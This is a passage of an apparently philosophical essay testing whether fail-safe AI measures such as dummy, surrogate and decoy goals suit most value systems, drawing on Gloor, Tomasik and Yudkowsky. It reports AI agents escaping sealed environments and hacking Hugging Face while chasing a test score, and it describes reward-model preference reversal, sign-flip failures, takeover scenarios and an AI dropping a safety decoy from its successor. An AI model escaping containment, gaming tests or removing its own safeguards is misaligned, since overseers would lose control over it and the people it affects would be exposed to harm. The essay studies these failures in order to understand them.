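Traditional utilitarianism can favour replacing humans even when humans are doing well. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö enthusiastically describes such a replacement in a Swedish text that Knutsson translates. Tännsjö imagines successors who are wiser and more peaceful than we are, and better at dealing with threats to their existence. The first would be genetically improved beings, and later ones would be artificial intelligences. He asks why we would not step down in their favour, and pictures a night sky in which each twinkling light is "a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing people to make room for these successors, and may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind.

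For someone with these hopes, an empty universe is a terrible outcome. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would have created an enormous number of minds, most of them happy and a few miserable. A dummy goal that leads it to create no minds would prevent all the misery, but it would also prevent the happy lives, which are the only thing in that future that an admirer of AI successors would value. Humans die either way, so the objection doesn't depend on their survival.

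This case isn't far-fetched. Gloor's 2016 report focuses on the suffering that an uncontrolled AI might cause, but in 2018 he wrote that such an AI would probably also create vast amounts of happiness, simply because it would do so much. By a traditional utilitarian's standards, a failure without any minds would be no better than that outcome if the happiness roughly matched the suffering, and worse if there was more happiness than suffering.

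Sotala's example of one suffering galaxy among 500 happy ones raised the same problem for classical utilitarians, and in 2018 Gloor extended the point to most other views. He thought that ending such suffering in a targeted way would be good under virtually all value systems, but that preventing the happiness along with it would be good only under the few that focus almost exclusively on preventing bad things. This is an important limit on the 2016 claim, because a measure that makes a failure benign by making the outcome lifeless may have the support of negative utilitarians and antinatalists but can't be assumed to satisfy "virtually all" value systems.

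A targeted measure may still require giving up some happiness. In the 2016 report, Gloor worried that even an AI built to maximise happiness could cause a lot of suffering, because it would accept suffering to create happy minds sooner or with fewer resources. He suggested that it might avoid most of this suffering by using different algorithms and running fewer or less detailed simulations, perhaps while giving up no more than 15% of the happy minds. Suppose the AI would otherwise create 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Someone who weights them equally would refuse to give up 15 units of happiness to prevent at most 5 of suffering. The same person would accept that loss if the AI would otherwise create 30 units of suffering and the precautions prevented 20 of them.

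Surrogate goals should be easier for someone like Tännsjö to accept. If an AI's enemies threaten a harmless extra goal instead of its happy minds, those minds can go on existing and have less to fear. Negative utilitarians and antinatalists can welcome the reduction in suffering too, and have no obvious reason to object unless surrogate goals also help the AI create more minds.

### Why extinction from AI is different

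In 2018, Gloor considered how extinction looks to a much wider group than negative utilitarians. He called a value system downside-focused if in practice it prioritizes making very bad futures less likely, and upside-focused if it prioritizes making very good futures more likely. A downside-focused view can also value happiness. Gloor estimated that a view would qualify if it treated reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best kinds of happiness. Someone with such a view might rank flourishing well above extinction and still worry about what survivors would do.

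The main worry behind these views is that humans could colonise other planets and create suffering there. Extinction would prevent this, but most catastrophes might not, because some people would survive and rebuild. Gloor therefore asked how likely a catastrophe is to delay space colonisation instead of preventing it, and whether a rebuilt civilisation would do better or worse than ours.

After talking to people who had studied recovery from disasters, he estimated that about 80 to 93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay colonisation, while the other 7 to 20% would prevent it permanently. Even a long delay would matter little, because galaxies last for billions of years.

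Gloor concluded that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10 to 20% more likely. That figure seems to apply only if a catastrophe would otherwise occur. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten, preventing it raises the chance of colonisation by at most about 2 percentage points.

Downside-focused people also have a reason to favour preventing a catastrophe. Gloor thought it more likely than not that a rebuilt civilisation would be worse than ours, perhaps because of worse values or more hostile relations between countries. Preventing nuclear war might also make the world more stable and arms races less likely. He judged that these benefits didn't fully make up for the greater chance of colonisation, but said he wasn't confident.

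He was somewhat more confident that a downside-focused view should count a measure as harmful if its only effect was to help civilisation recover after a collapse, because that would make colonisation more likely in worse circumstances. But real measures usually have other effects. New sources of food, for example, might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, or let people rebuild from a less desperate position.

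These judgements depend a good deal on pessimism about the future. Gloor guessed that a future close to an enormous paradise was about 40 times less likely than one in which space colonisation leads to far less happiness. More hopeful people could share his values and reach the opposite conclusion. Either way, he didn't think preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war was a promising way to reduce suffering.

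He reached a different conclusion about AI. A nuclear war would set technology back, but a superintelligent AI would advance it and probably colonise space. An AI that killed everyone could therefore cause the space colonisation that human extinction would otherwise prevent. This gives downside-focused people a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, or at least to make it benign. Whether ordinary alignment research is a safe way to do so is a separate question.

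Gloor's doubts about preventing other kinds of extinction therefore don't count against his claim about fail-safe measures. A downside-focused person can be unenthusiastic about preparing for pandemics and still want researchers to work on dummy goals for AI.

### Could these views make extinction more likely?

Others fear that people who prefer extinction to a risky future might try to bring it about. Knutsson observes that for decades critics have portrayed negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics. Toby Ord, for example, wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means".

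A less dramatic version of this fear matters more for safety research. Someone has to decide when a backup goal should take over. Suppose the takeover would leave nobody alive, and the AI would otherwise produce either flourishing or vast suffering. If flourishing is as good as vast suffering is bad, compared with extinction, the backup should take over only when the chance of vast suffering is above 50%. If vast suffering is 100 times as bad as flourishing is good, it should take over when that chance is above about 1%. Someone who ranks extinction above flourishing would always want it to take over.

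People who want humanity to flourish could therefore accept the idea of a backup goal but refuse to let a negative utilitarian set the threshold. They would want to know how reliable the usual reassurances are, and whether those reassurances follow from the views that welcome extinction or from other beliefs their supporters happen to hold.

Tactics are part of the answer. Knutsson argues that negative utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with others, since this improves their chances of achieving at least their most important goals. These reasons do follow from negative utilitarianism, given how people respond to threats. But Smart's remark about tyranny applies here too. Losing everyone's trust would be a serious setback, but only if an attempt at extinction failed, so tactical reasons would do little to stop someone who was certain of success.

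Knutsson also describes an argument that would apply even then. According to some theories of rational choice, our decisions are evidence about what similar agents will do elsewhere. In a large enough universe, someone who killed everyone on Earth would have to expect many similar agents elsewhere to do things that the killer would hate. This could outweigh the benefits of extinction. But negative utilitarianism doesn't include a theory of rational choice, so a negative utilitarian could reject the theories this argument relies on.

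Utilitarians also often say that a good person should develop a character that would never consider killing everyone. Knutsson doesn't think this solves the problem, because the killing could still be right according to the theory, and the best character for a president or dictator might include a willingness to do it in special circumstances.

Gloor argued that downside-focused altruists should not increase the risk of extinction and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering. He gave two main reasons, both of which rely on more than a concern for suffering. One is that morality may include respect for other people's goals as well as care for their welfare. Most people want humanity to continue, so someone who gives similar weight to both would oppose extinction even if care alone favoured it. This position is coherent, but someone who holds it is not a strict negative utilitarian.

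The other reason is moral uncertainty. People who think they might be wrong about ethics have a reason not to destroy something that could be enormously valuable. The strength of this reason depends on how much they doubt their own view, so it doesn't apply to a fully convinced negative utilitarian.

Some people go further and argue that even a small doubt should make survival a top priority, because our descendants could study ethics and decide later whether to colonise space. Gloor thought this argument had some merit but that people overstated it. Descendants wise enough to make that decision well would probably avoid most of the worst futures anyway. The greater danger is that careful and compassionate people won't be in control.

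Duties to people who already exist give more dependable protection, but only in some of these views. Benatar holds that many lives are worth continuing, and the voluntary extinction movement refuses to shorten lives, so both have their own reasons to oppose an AI that kills everyone. A strict negative utilitarian would need a reason from outside the theory, because a painless death harms nobody by that standard.

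The best reason for a negative utilitarian not to use AI to cause extinction is that the AI might create far more suffering than it ended. This reason follows from negative utilitarianism itself, but fail-safe research could weaken it. If researchers made it almost certain that an escaped AI would leave an empty universe, a negative utilitarian would have much less reason to fear one. Someone who wants humanity to survive could then object to publishing the research, even if they didn't object to using it.

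## Views that permit, discount or want suffering

People with some value systems can reject a measure against vast suffering even if it doesn't change who lives or dies. A classical utilitarian may find it too expensive. People who believe in eternal punishment, or who enjoy cruelty, may want some of the suffering to happen. Others think AI systems can't suffer and see no point in protecting them. People who think AI systems matter may object to how the measure treats them.

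### Suffering as an acceptable cost

An AI built to maximise happiness would still count suffering as bad, but Gloor thought that if enough happiness were at stake, it would act about as "recklessly" as one built only to make paperclips.

Suppose this AI is about to create 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. It could screen its programs for signs of suffering, which would prevent 9 of the 10 units. The screening would use 2% of its computing power, so it would create 20 fewer units of happiness. The total is 1,000 − 10 = 990 without screening and 980 − 1 = 979 with it. The AI therefore rejects a precaution that would prevent 90% of the suffering, only because the 20 units of happiness lost outweigh the 9 units of suffering prevented.

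A bigger future wouldn't change this, because the happiness lost would grow along with the suffering prevented. The choice depends on the ratio of suffering to happiness. With one unit of suffering for every 100 of happiness, the AI would give up at most 1% of the happiness, even to prevent all of the suffering. It would accept a precaution that gives up 15% of the happiness to remove 90% of the suffering only if there were at least one unit of suffering for every six of happiness.

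Gloor's 15% figure was for an AI that takes cooperation with suffering reducers into account. A utilitarian might agree to give up that 15% as a compromise before anyone knows who will control the decisive AI. Suppose utilitarians have an 80% chance of controlling it, and suffering reducers, who would create no minds at all, have the other 20%. Without an agreement, the utilitarians can expect 0.8 × 990 = 792 units. If both sides agree that the winner will create the happy minds but take the 15% precaution, the total is 850 − 1 = 849. The suffering reducers also gain, because the expected suffering falls from 8 units to 1.

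With these numbers, the utilitarians benefit from the agreement only if their rivals have more than about a 14% chance of winning. Suffering reducers are a small group, so a chance that high seems optimistic. With the less demanding screening, the threshold would be only about 1%. Either way, the utilitarians' AI would have a reason to break the agreement once in control, unless its makers had designed it to keep such promises.

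Utilitarians do not object to the reduction in suffering itself, and in this example they would welcome any precaution that reduced happiness by less than 0.9%. Someone who gave suffering two and a half times the weight of happiness would accept the screening as it stands. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the benefits of worst-case measures always outweigh their drawbacks, but not the claim that measures with small enough drawbacks satisfy every, or almost every, value system.

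### Deserved punishment and cruelty

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that it is good in itself when they do. Michael Moore, a prominent retributivist, holds that deserved suffering is enough to justify punishment (Bauer and Poama 2020, *Does suffering suffice?*). Most people's views about punishment are partly retributive, but they usually want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and not forever, so this kind of view gives them no reason to want a galaxy full of suffering minds.

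Some people want much more severe punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about how fanatical movements could harm the long-term future, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme and endless punishment. The researchers analysed only the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale, and five or more counted as agreement.

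Many people answered inconsistently, so the researchers added two conditions. Participants also had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, and to answer another question by saying that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever. The table shows the range of national results for people who met both conditions and agreed with each statement.

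| Statement, in brief | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain for the deserving | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures are uncertain because the researchers left out almost two-thirds of the people they surveyed, the online samples weren't representative, and translation may have changed what some questions meant. People may also say things about an imaginary hell that they would never act on. Still, the extra conditions make it harder to dismiss the results as careless answers.

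The punishment these people endorse could easily amount to an s-risk. If one percent of eight billion people, or 80 million, suffered for a billion years, they would endure a total of 8 × 10^16 years of unbearable pain. Roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived, and even if each had lived to 100, their lives would total only 10^13 years.

Someone who wants a hell might still accept a fail-safe measure. The victims of an uncontrolled AI might be simulated animals, which have done nothing to deserve punishment. Even if the AI tormented every human, the innocent would suffer along with the guilty. More than half of the survey's participants said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. Someone who thinks 7% deserve it would count about 13 undeserving victims for every deserving one, and would want that outcome only if they cared over 13 times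 as much about punishing a guilty person as about sparing an innocent one.

Believers in a religious hell have a further reason not to object, because Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. Most believers would consider it blasphemous for humans to build a hell of their own. Hell is central to both religions, and Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked, but giving a test system a harmless goal does not interfere with divine punishment. Many Christians also reject eternal torment, believing that God will eventually save everyone or that unredeemed souls cease to exist. Religions that teach eternal punishment can therefore be counted among the value systems that accept the measure.

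A rule that prevents AI from ever inflicting extreme pain, whoever is in control, is easier to object to. It would count as worst-case AI safety in Baumann's broad sense, but not as a fail-safe measure, because it would apply even when the AI was doing what its owners wanted. People who say they would build a system of endless punishment have a direct reason to oppose the rule. If the survey is roughly right, at least some countries have too many such people for the rule to satisfy "almost every" person's values.

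Some people who want evildoers to suffer might accept the rule as insurance, since their enemies might get hold of a powerful AI and consider them evil. Someone who thought either side equally likely to get such an AI might well prefer that nobody had a hell. This reasoning is least likely to persuade fanatics, who matter most here, because they tend to see compromise as betrayal and to be certain that their side will win.

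Unlike retributivists, sadists want others to suffer whether or not they deserve it. Althaus distinguishes people who enjoy inflicting suffering from fanatics who think inflicting it is morally good, although the two groups overlap. In the survey, wanting to create hell correlated modestly (0.25) with a measure of sadism. One of the galaxy owners in Gloor's example might be a sadist who is amused by other people's pain and would oppose any rule that prevented it.

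However, most sadists presumably want to cause or watch suffering, and they can do neither once an AI has killed them. Only someone who wants suffering to exist, whoever causes it and whether or not anyone enjoys it, has a reason to reject a dummy goal that takes effect after everyone is dead. Such people may exist, which is enough to refute "every value system". The weaker claim of "almost every" still holds for fail-safe measures, but it looks doubtful for a general ban on using AI to inflict extreme pain.

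### Minds that may not be able to suffer

Much of the suffering that worst-case researchers worry about would happen in computers. Someone can discount it because they think computers can't suffer, or because they think a computer's suffering wouldn't matter even if it were real. New evidence about consciousness could change the first view, which is a factual belief, but not the second, which is a value.

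A public dispute in late 2026 shows how much people disagree on the factual question. The AI company Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which was published on 8 October and took effect on 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent reason, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Frustration, dark fiction and testing are still allowed. Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, according to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*.

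Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can suffer. In the constitution it uses to train the model, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter in their own right) but thinks the question is "live enough to warrant caution".

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects this approach. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), published a few weeks before the ban, he wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and must stay that way. He made three main objections. Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its moral status, so the fact that Claude does so is not evidence of anything. The company also encourages human-like traits that make Claude seem to have a self. And he thinks a growing body of research suggests that consciousness may arise only in living things.

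Suleyman's larger concern is control. He argued that if developers train an AI to believe that it may be conscious and have rights, it may act as though people owe it freedom. He cited a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped their supposedly sealed environments and worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face, and he asked readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were imprisoning them unfairly. After the ban, a podcast host asked whether Microsoft would do anything similar. He replied, "No. Not while I'm around," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026) reported that he nevertheless shares Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely.

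Suleyman is right that a model's trained remarks about itself are poor evidence that it can suffer, but that doesn't show that it can't. He writes that the science of consciousness "is not settled", which is hard to reconcile with his flat claim that AIs do not suffer. The Hugging Face incident also doesn't show that concern for AI welfare makes systems harder to control. By his own account, the agents got out of control while trying to get a better score on a test, without any belief in their rights. His prediction might still be right, and it would be unwise to wait for an AI to confirm it.

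For someone unsure whether digital minds can suffer, the number of minds matters a great deal. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that simulated animals can suffer should value protecting a trillion of them from possible suffering as much as preventing the certain suffering of 10 billion similar animals. Only someone who is practically certain that digital minds can't suffer, or who gives their suffering no weight, would see protecting them as a use of resources with no benefit.

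Such people may be fairly common. TechSpot's article cites a 2024 survey of 300 people in the US in which 67% attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, so about a third apparently attributed none. But they might answer differently about a detailed simulation of an animal's brain.

Even a complete sceptic about digital sentience has little reason to oppose most worst-case measures. If digital minds have no experiences, a universe full of them is no better or worse than an empty one. The sceptic therefore wouldn't mind losing even happy digital minds, unlike people who hope for AI successors. Surrogate goals could benefit the sceptic directly by drawing threats away from humans. Suleyman, who wants AIs to remain without feelings, could welcome a measure that makes an AI less likely to create minds that might have them.

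His argument about control applies to training an AI to think about its own welfare, which the 2016 fail-safe measures don't require. If a measure did require it and he is right about the result, people with almost any values could object, because few people want an AI that nobody can control. Otherwise, scepticism about AI suffering refutes only the claim that measures are "worth the cost", and only for measures whose main purpose is to protect digital minds.

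### Wronging an AI to make it safe

People who take AI welfare seriously can object for the opposite reason. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that aligning AI systems that merit moral consideration is likely to wrong them. For moral consideration, they require only a non-negligible chance that the system has interests that matter in their own right.

Their main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. In 2080, a company builds her by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is too disordered for her to have beliefs or desires. The company keeps adjusting her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company secretly places her in virtual situations to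 test whether she is safe. During this process, it confines her, watches her and modifies her goals.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ethical challenges, based on widely shared judgements about wrongs done to humans, such as deception, destruction and causing suffering. They ask whether the same challenges apply to the advanced successors of today's language models. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems that merit moral consideration, and that developers should delay doing so until the ethical problems are resolved. They don't recommend creating unaligned systems instead, or claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

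*AI Welfare Risks*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, makes the related argument that near-future AI systems may have welfare, so restricting their behaviour or training them through rewards could harm them. The paper describes this as a partial tension between AI welfare and safety.

The same concern applies to several worst-case measures. A backup goal replaces what an AI cares about, possibly against its wishes. Interruptibility lets people stop the AI whenever they choose. Surrogate goals are a less obvious case. Engineers choose a surrogate goal because people lose nothing when someone thwarts it, but the AI might lose something. If a being's life goes badly when its desires are frustrated, an AI that really wants the surrogate goal is worse off when an enemy carries out a threat against that goal. Similarly, most parents would hesitate to give a child an obsession with marbles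 so that kidnappers would threaten the marbles instead of the family, even though the child might be safer.

Adding a surrogate goal to Emma after she can think clearly would override desires she already has, but choosing a dummy goal for a system that doesn't exist yet overrides nobody's desires. Its makers have to give it some goal anyway. The dummy goal may be strange, but giving it to the system isn't obviously a greater wrong than giving it whatever goal they would otherwise have chosen.

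Defenders of safety work also point out that AI systems could be among those who benefit most from it. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, an online discussion, recounts the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare than human control. One reason, given in Gloor's 2016 report, is that an uncontrolled AI might rely on huge numbers of digital workers and not care whether they suffered. Preventing such a takeover would protect far more AI minds than any safety test is likely to harm.

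Some measures may avoid the conflict. *Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay about AI welfare, acknowledges real tensions but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect humans. It warns that people who focus on the tensions may miss these opportunities. Not creating AI systems that can suffer would satisfy both concerns, though Bradley and Saad think this may be unrealistic.

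These replies should satisfy someone who wants as few AI minds as possible to suffer or be wronged. They won't satisfy someone who thinks it is always wrong to alter or confine a mind without its consent, however many others benefit. Measures such as adding a backup goal to an AI that already has moral status therefore don't satisfy every value system. They could still satisfy almost every one, because many people who believe in rights allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, and because the objection mostly doesn't apply to measures that engineers build in before there is a mind to wrong.

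## Conflicts with preventing extinction and aligning AI

People who want humanity to survive and flourish often see aligned AI as the best way to achieve this, so they may object to a measure that makes alignment harder even if they also want to prevent vast suffering. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann expected few such conflicts because we will design artificial agents from scratch. Engineers can include both alignment and worst-case safety in the design from the start, whereas a dog breeder has to work with traits that tend to come together.

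This is a reason to think that some design meets both requirements, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it in time or that the requirements never conflict. They might conflict over how much an AI should know about human values. An aligned AI seems to need a description of what people want. But a complete description also covers what they most want to avoid, and a mistake could make the AI pursue that instead.

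Gloor wrote in a comment under Baumann's essay that the worst failures, which arguably account for most of the expected harm, would not arise if nobody had tried to align AI. Another commenter was less sure, because an AI that nobody tried to align could still create suffering as a by-product or get into conflicts with aligned AIs.

### Two kinds of near miss

Brian Tomasik, who gave Gloor the central idea for the 2016 report, describes two examples of near misses on the website Reducing Suffering.

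In the first example, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values, and its makers tell it to maximise them. A cosmic ray then changes a plus sign in its memory to a minus sign. The AI now minimises human values just as competently, and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could catch a programmer's sign error by specifying the goal separately.

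People do make this kind of mistake. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

A sign error has also reversed the training of a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a model to write cheerful text, using a reward based on people's ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing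 else, even when the prompt was innocent. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately reversed the preferences of a reward model, a model that scores other AI systems' answers during training. They started with two reward models that always preferred sound advice to harmful advice, and trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. One of the models then preferred harmful advice in 86 to 97% of cases across seven fields it had not been trained on, such as law and home safety. Its score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points, so a developer who relied on that test could easily miss the change.

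The reversal was far from complete. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer in only 17% or 37% of cases, depending on the training field. Preferring bad advice is also very different from wanting to maximize suffering. But the experiment shows that a small set of wrong labels can reverse many related preferences without making a system generally incompetent.

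In Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, an AI is supposed to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills space with minds that have severe depression, anxiety or other mental illnesses. This doesn't require a reversal and is close to the near miss in Gloor's 2016 report. Each region of space would contain much less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. However, the mistake may be harder to notice. Someone who read a few outputs of the 2019 model would have seen the problem at once, but a creature with an unfamiliar mind might look happy when it isn't.

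In both examples, people can make the future worse by their own standards when they persuade others to share their values. If animal advocates succeed in adding concern for insects to an AI's goal, a sign flip produces tormented insects as well as humans. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for cows could also backfire. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. An advocate who values a cow at more than 1/28 of a human would therefore consider a universe of miserable cows worse than a universe of equally miserable humans.

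### Tomasik's one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show why this matters so much to people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Let M be the most suffering that the future could possibly contain. Suppose that, by default, we should expect it to contain only a millionth of M. If engineers give an AI an explicit concern for suffering and everything goes well, the most they can prevent is that millionth. But if the sign flips, the AI creates all of M. With a probability p of a sign flip, the expected suffering is

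p × M

compared with 0.000001 × M if the engineers had left the concern out. Specifying it therefore does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million. This is generous to the engineers, because it assumes that success prevents all suffering. If success prevented only half, the threshold would fall to about one in two million.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no overall view on whether concern for suffering is harmful. He suspects it is quite positive among people who can do more research on these questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI.

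Someone who also values happiness gets a very different answer. Suppose an AI with the correct goal would create as much happiness as possible, an AI with the wrong sign would create as much suffering as possible, and an AI with an unrelated goal would create almost none of either. Count the greatest possible happiness as 1 and the greatest possible suffering as −w. Giving the AI human values is then better than giving it an unrelated goal if

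1 − p > p × w

which means that p must be less than 1/(1 + w).

| What the view counts | Highest acceptable chance of a sign flip |
|---|---|
| Only happiness | Almost 100% |
| Happiness and suffering equally | 50% |
| Suffering 100 times as much | About 1% |
| Suffering 1,000 times as much | About 0.1% |
| Only suffering | 0.0001% |

Most of these people would want to go ahead at a one-in-a-thousand risk of a sign flip, but someone who cares only about suffering would be horrified. They disagree about whether to align AI with human values at all. But everyone in the table benefits if p falls, so they can all support a safeguard against sign errors that takes little effort, such as checking the sign of an AI's goal.

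They would disagree more about changing the goal itself. Tomasik notes that negative and classical utilitarianism are equally dangerous in SignFlip, because both rank the same future last. The safest goal there would be to care only about happiness, since an AI with the opposite goal would prevent happiness without seeking to cause suffering. In MisconfiguredMinds, the safest goal would be to care only about suffering, because the AI would have no reason to fill space with minds. Choosing the safer goal therefore requires knowing which mistake to expect.

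The essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* gives a reason to think p is tiny. Building a hell takes about as much precision as building a utopia, because the two specifications are almost the same apart from the sign. If our tools are good enough to build a hell, they are very probably good enough to build a utopia. If they aren't good enough for either, we get an AI with more or less random goals, which kills us quickly. Only a very narrow range of technical skill would let us build a suffering-maximiser by accident.

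This is a good reply to the idea that clumsy engineers will stumble into the worst possible future, but it is less reassuring about skilled engineers. The 2019 researchers' bug was so effective because they were able to train a model to write cheerful text. The argument also applies less well to MisconfiguredMinds, where the AI needs only a rough idea of what a mind is. And the essay's phrase "vanishingly unlikely" could still mean a probability above one in a million.

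### Why near-miss risk might rise before it falls

Near misses would hardly ever happen if nobody did any alignment research, because AI systems would end up with goals unrelated to human values, and they would never happen if alignment research were perfect. Tomasik concludes that the risk must peak somewhere in between. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100%.

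A simple model produces such a curve. In the model, alignment has two steps, getting an AI to pursue human values at all and then getting those values exactly right, and research raises the chance of success equally at both. An AI that succeeds only at the first step is a near miss. The last column of the table assumes that an AI with unrelated goals causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 10, and an aligned AI causes none.

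| Chance of success at each step | Unrelated goals | Near miss | Aligned | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

In this model, research has to reach a 90% success rate at each step before expected suffering falls back to its starting level. Someone who wants a flourishing future would support the research throughout, because the chance of an aligned AI keeps rising. Someone who cares only about suffering would want to stop it at the beginning unless they expected the success rate to pass 90%.

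But the last column depends on the assumption that near misses are ten times worse. If they caused only as much suffering as an AI with unrelated goals, the expected suffering would fall from the start. Tomasik doesn't think it is obvious that near misses are worse. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, such as animals being eaten alive, while an AI that only maximized paperclips would simulate such agony whenever that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned one. But he thinks outcomes like SignFlip could be so terrible that they matter most even if they are very unlikely. He has no firm opinion, and it remains uncertain whether alignment research reduces suffering overall.

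He also thinks that people who worry about near misses would do better to work on avoiding them than to push the total amount of alignment research up or down. Gloor made a similar proposal in 2016: solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress would be unlikely to cause one. For example, researchers could compare what happens when an explicitly written goal goes wrong with what happens when an AI wrongly infers what people would want after long reflection. Supporters of ordinary alignment have little reason to object to this unless it delays their own work.

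### Staying far away from fates worse than death

Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, not for giving special weight to suffering. Yet he recommends a kind of worst-case safety in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He calls an outcome a hyperexistential catastrophe if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that an AI's design should be very different from any design that could lead to such an outcome, so that no simple mistake could turn one into the other.

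Engineers can't follow the same rule for extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. They can only try to prevent such mistakes, much as we rely on a calculator to answer 34 and not −34. But a fate worse than death is a much smaller target than extinction, because the AI has to single out particular terrible outcomes. Yudkowsky argues that since these outcomes are so bad and so narrow, we should try to stay far from them.

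Puri and Prakash found a small example of how even harmless training can leave less of a margin between good and bad answers. One of their reward models initially represented sound and harmful answers in directions about 28 degrees apart, at the point where it calculates a score. Training it to prefer harmful answers reduced the angle to 3.5 degrees. Training it to prefer politer medical answers, with no harmful ones included, reduced it to 4 degrees. After the politeness training, the model still preferred sound answers in most cases, but it preferred harmful advice in about 10% of cases, up from none.

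There seems to be an easy way to protect an AI that knows human values completely. Call those values V. Engineers could add a decoy, W, which treats some harmless object as the worst thing that could possibly exist. Yudkowsky's example is a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. The AI's full goal is then

U = V + W

If the sign of the AI's utility function flips, the AI fills the universe with sheets of paper instead of torment. This decoy might also draw threats away from people, as a surrogate goal would.

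The problem arises when the AI, still working correctly, builds a successor or edits its own goals. It wants as few of these sheets as possible. Nobody would make one by chance, so large numbers would exist only if the sign of the successor's goal flipped or someone wanted to threaten the successor. In both cases, the sheets would be made because the successor's goal includes them. A successor with only the goal V would lead to fewer sheets, so the AI leaves out W. The successor then knows human values completely and has no decoy.

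The decoy also has to be worse than torment by the AI's standards, or an AI with the wrong sign would choose torment instead. An AI with the right sign would therefore rather risk a universe of torment than a universe of paper, which gives it another reason to drop the decoy.

Yudkowsky mentions a possible repair, in which the decoy could be something that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, such as an unusually shaped rock forming somewhere. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because a successor without it wouldn't prevent the rock. But W has to be weak enough that the AI doesn't neglect everything else to look for such rocks.

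The weights would need care in other ways too. Suppose that a universe of torment scores −1,000,000, a universe of rocks scores −1,000,100, and the chance of a sign flip is one in a million. Keeping the decoy lowers the AI's expected score by 100 × 0.000001, or 0.0001 points. If preventing the natural rock is worth one point, the AI keeps the decoy. But if a universe of rocks scored −2 billion, keeping the decoy would lower the expected score by about 2,000 points, and the AI would drop it. Engineers already worry about giving the system the wrong goals, and they would have to balance these weights correctly as well.

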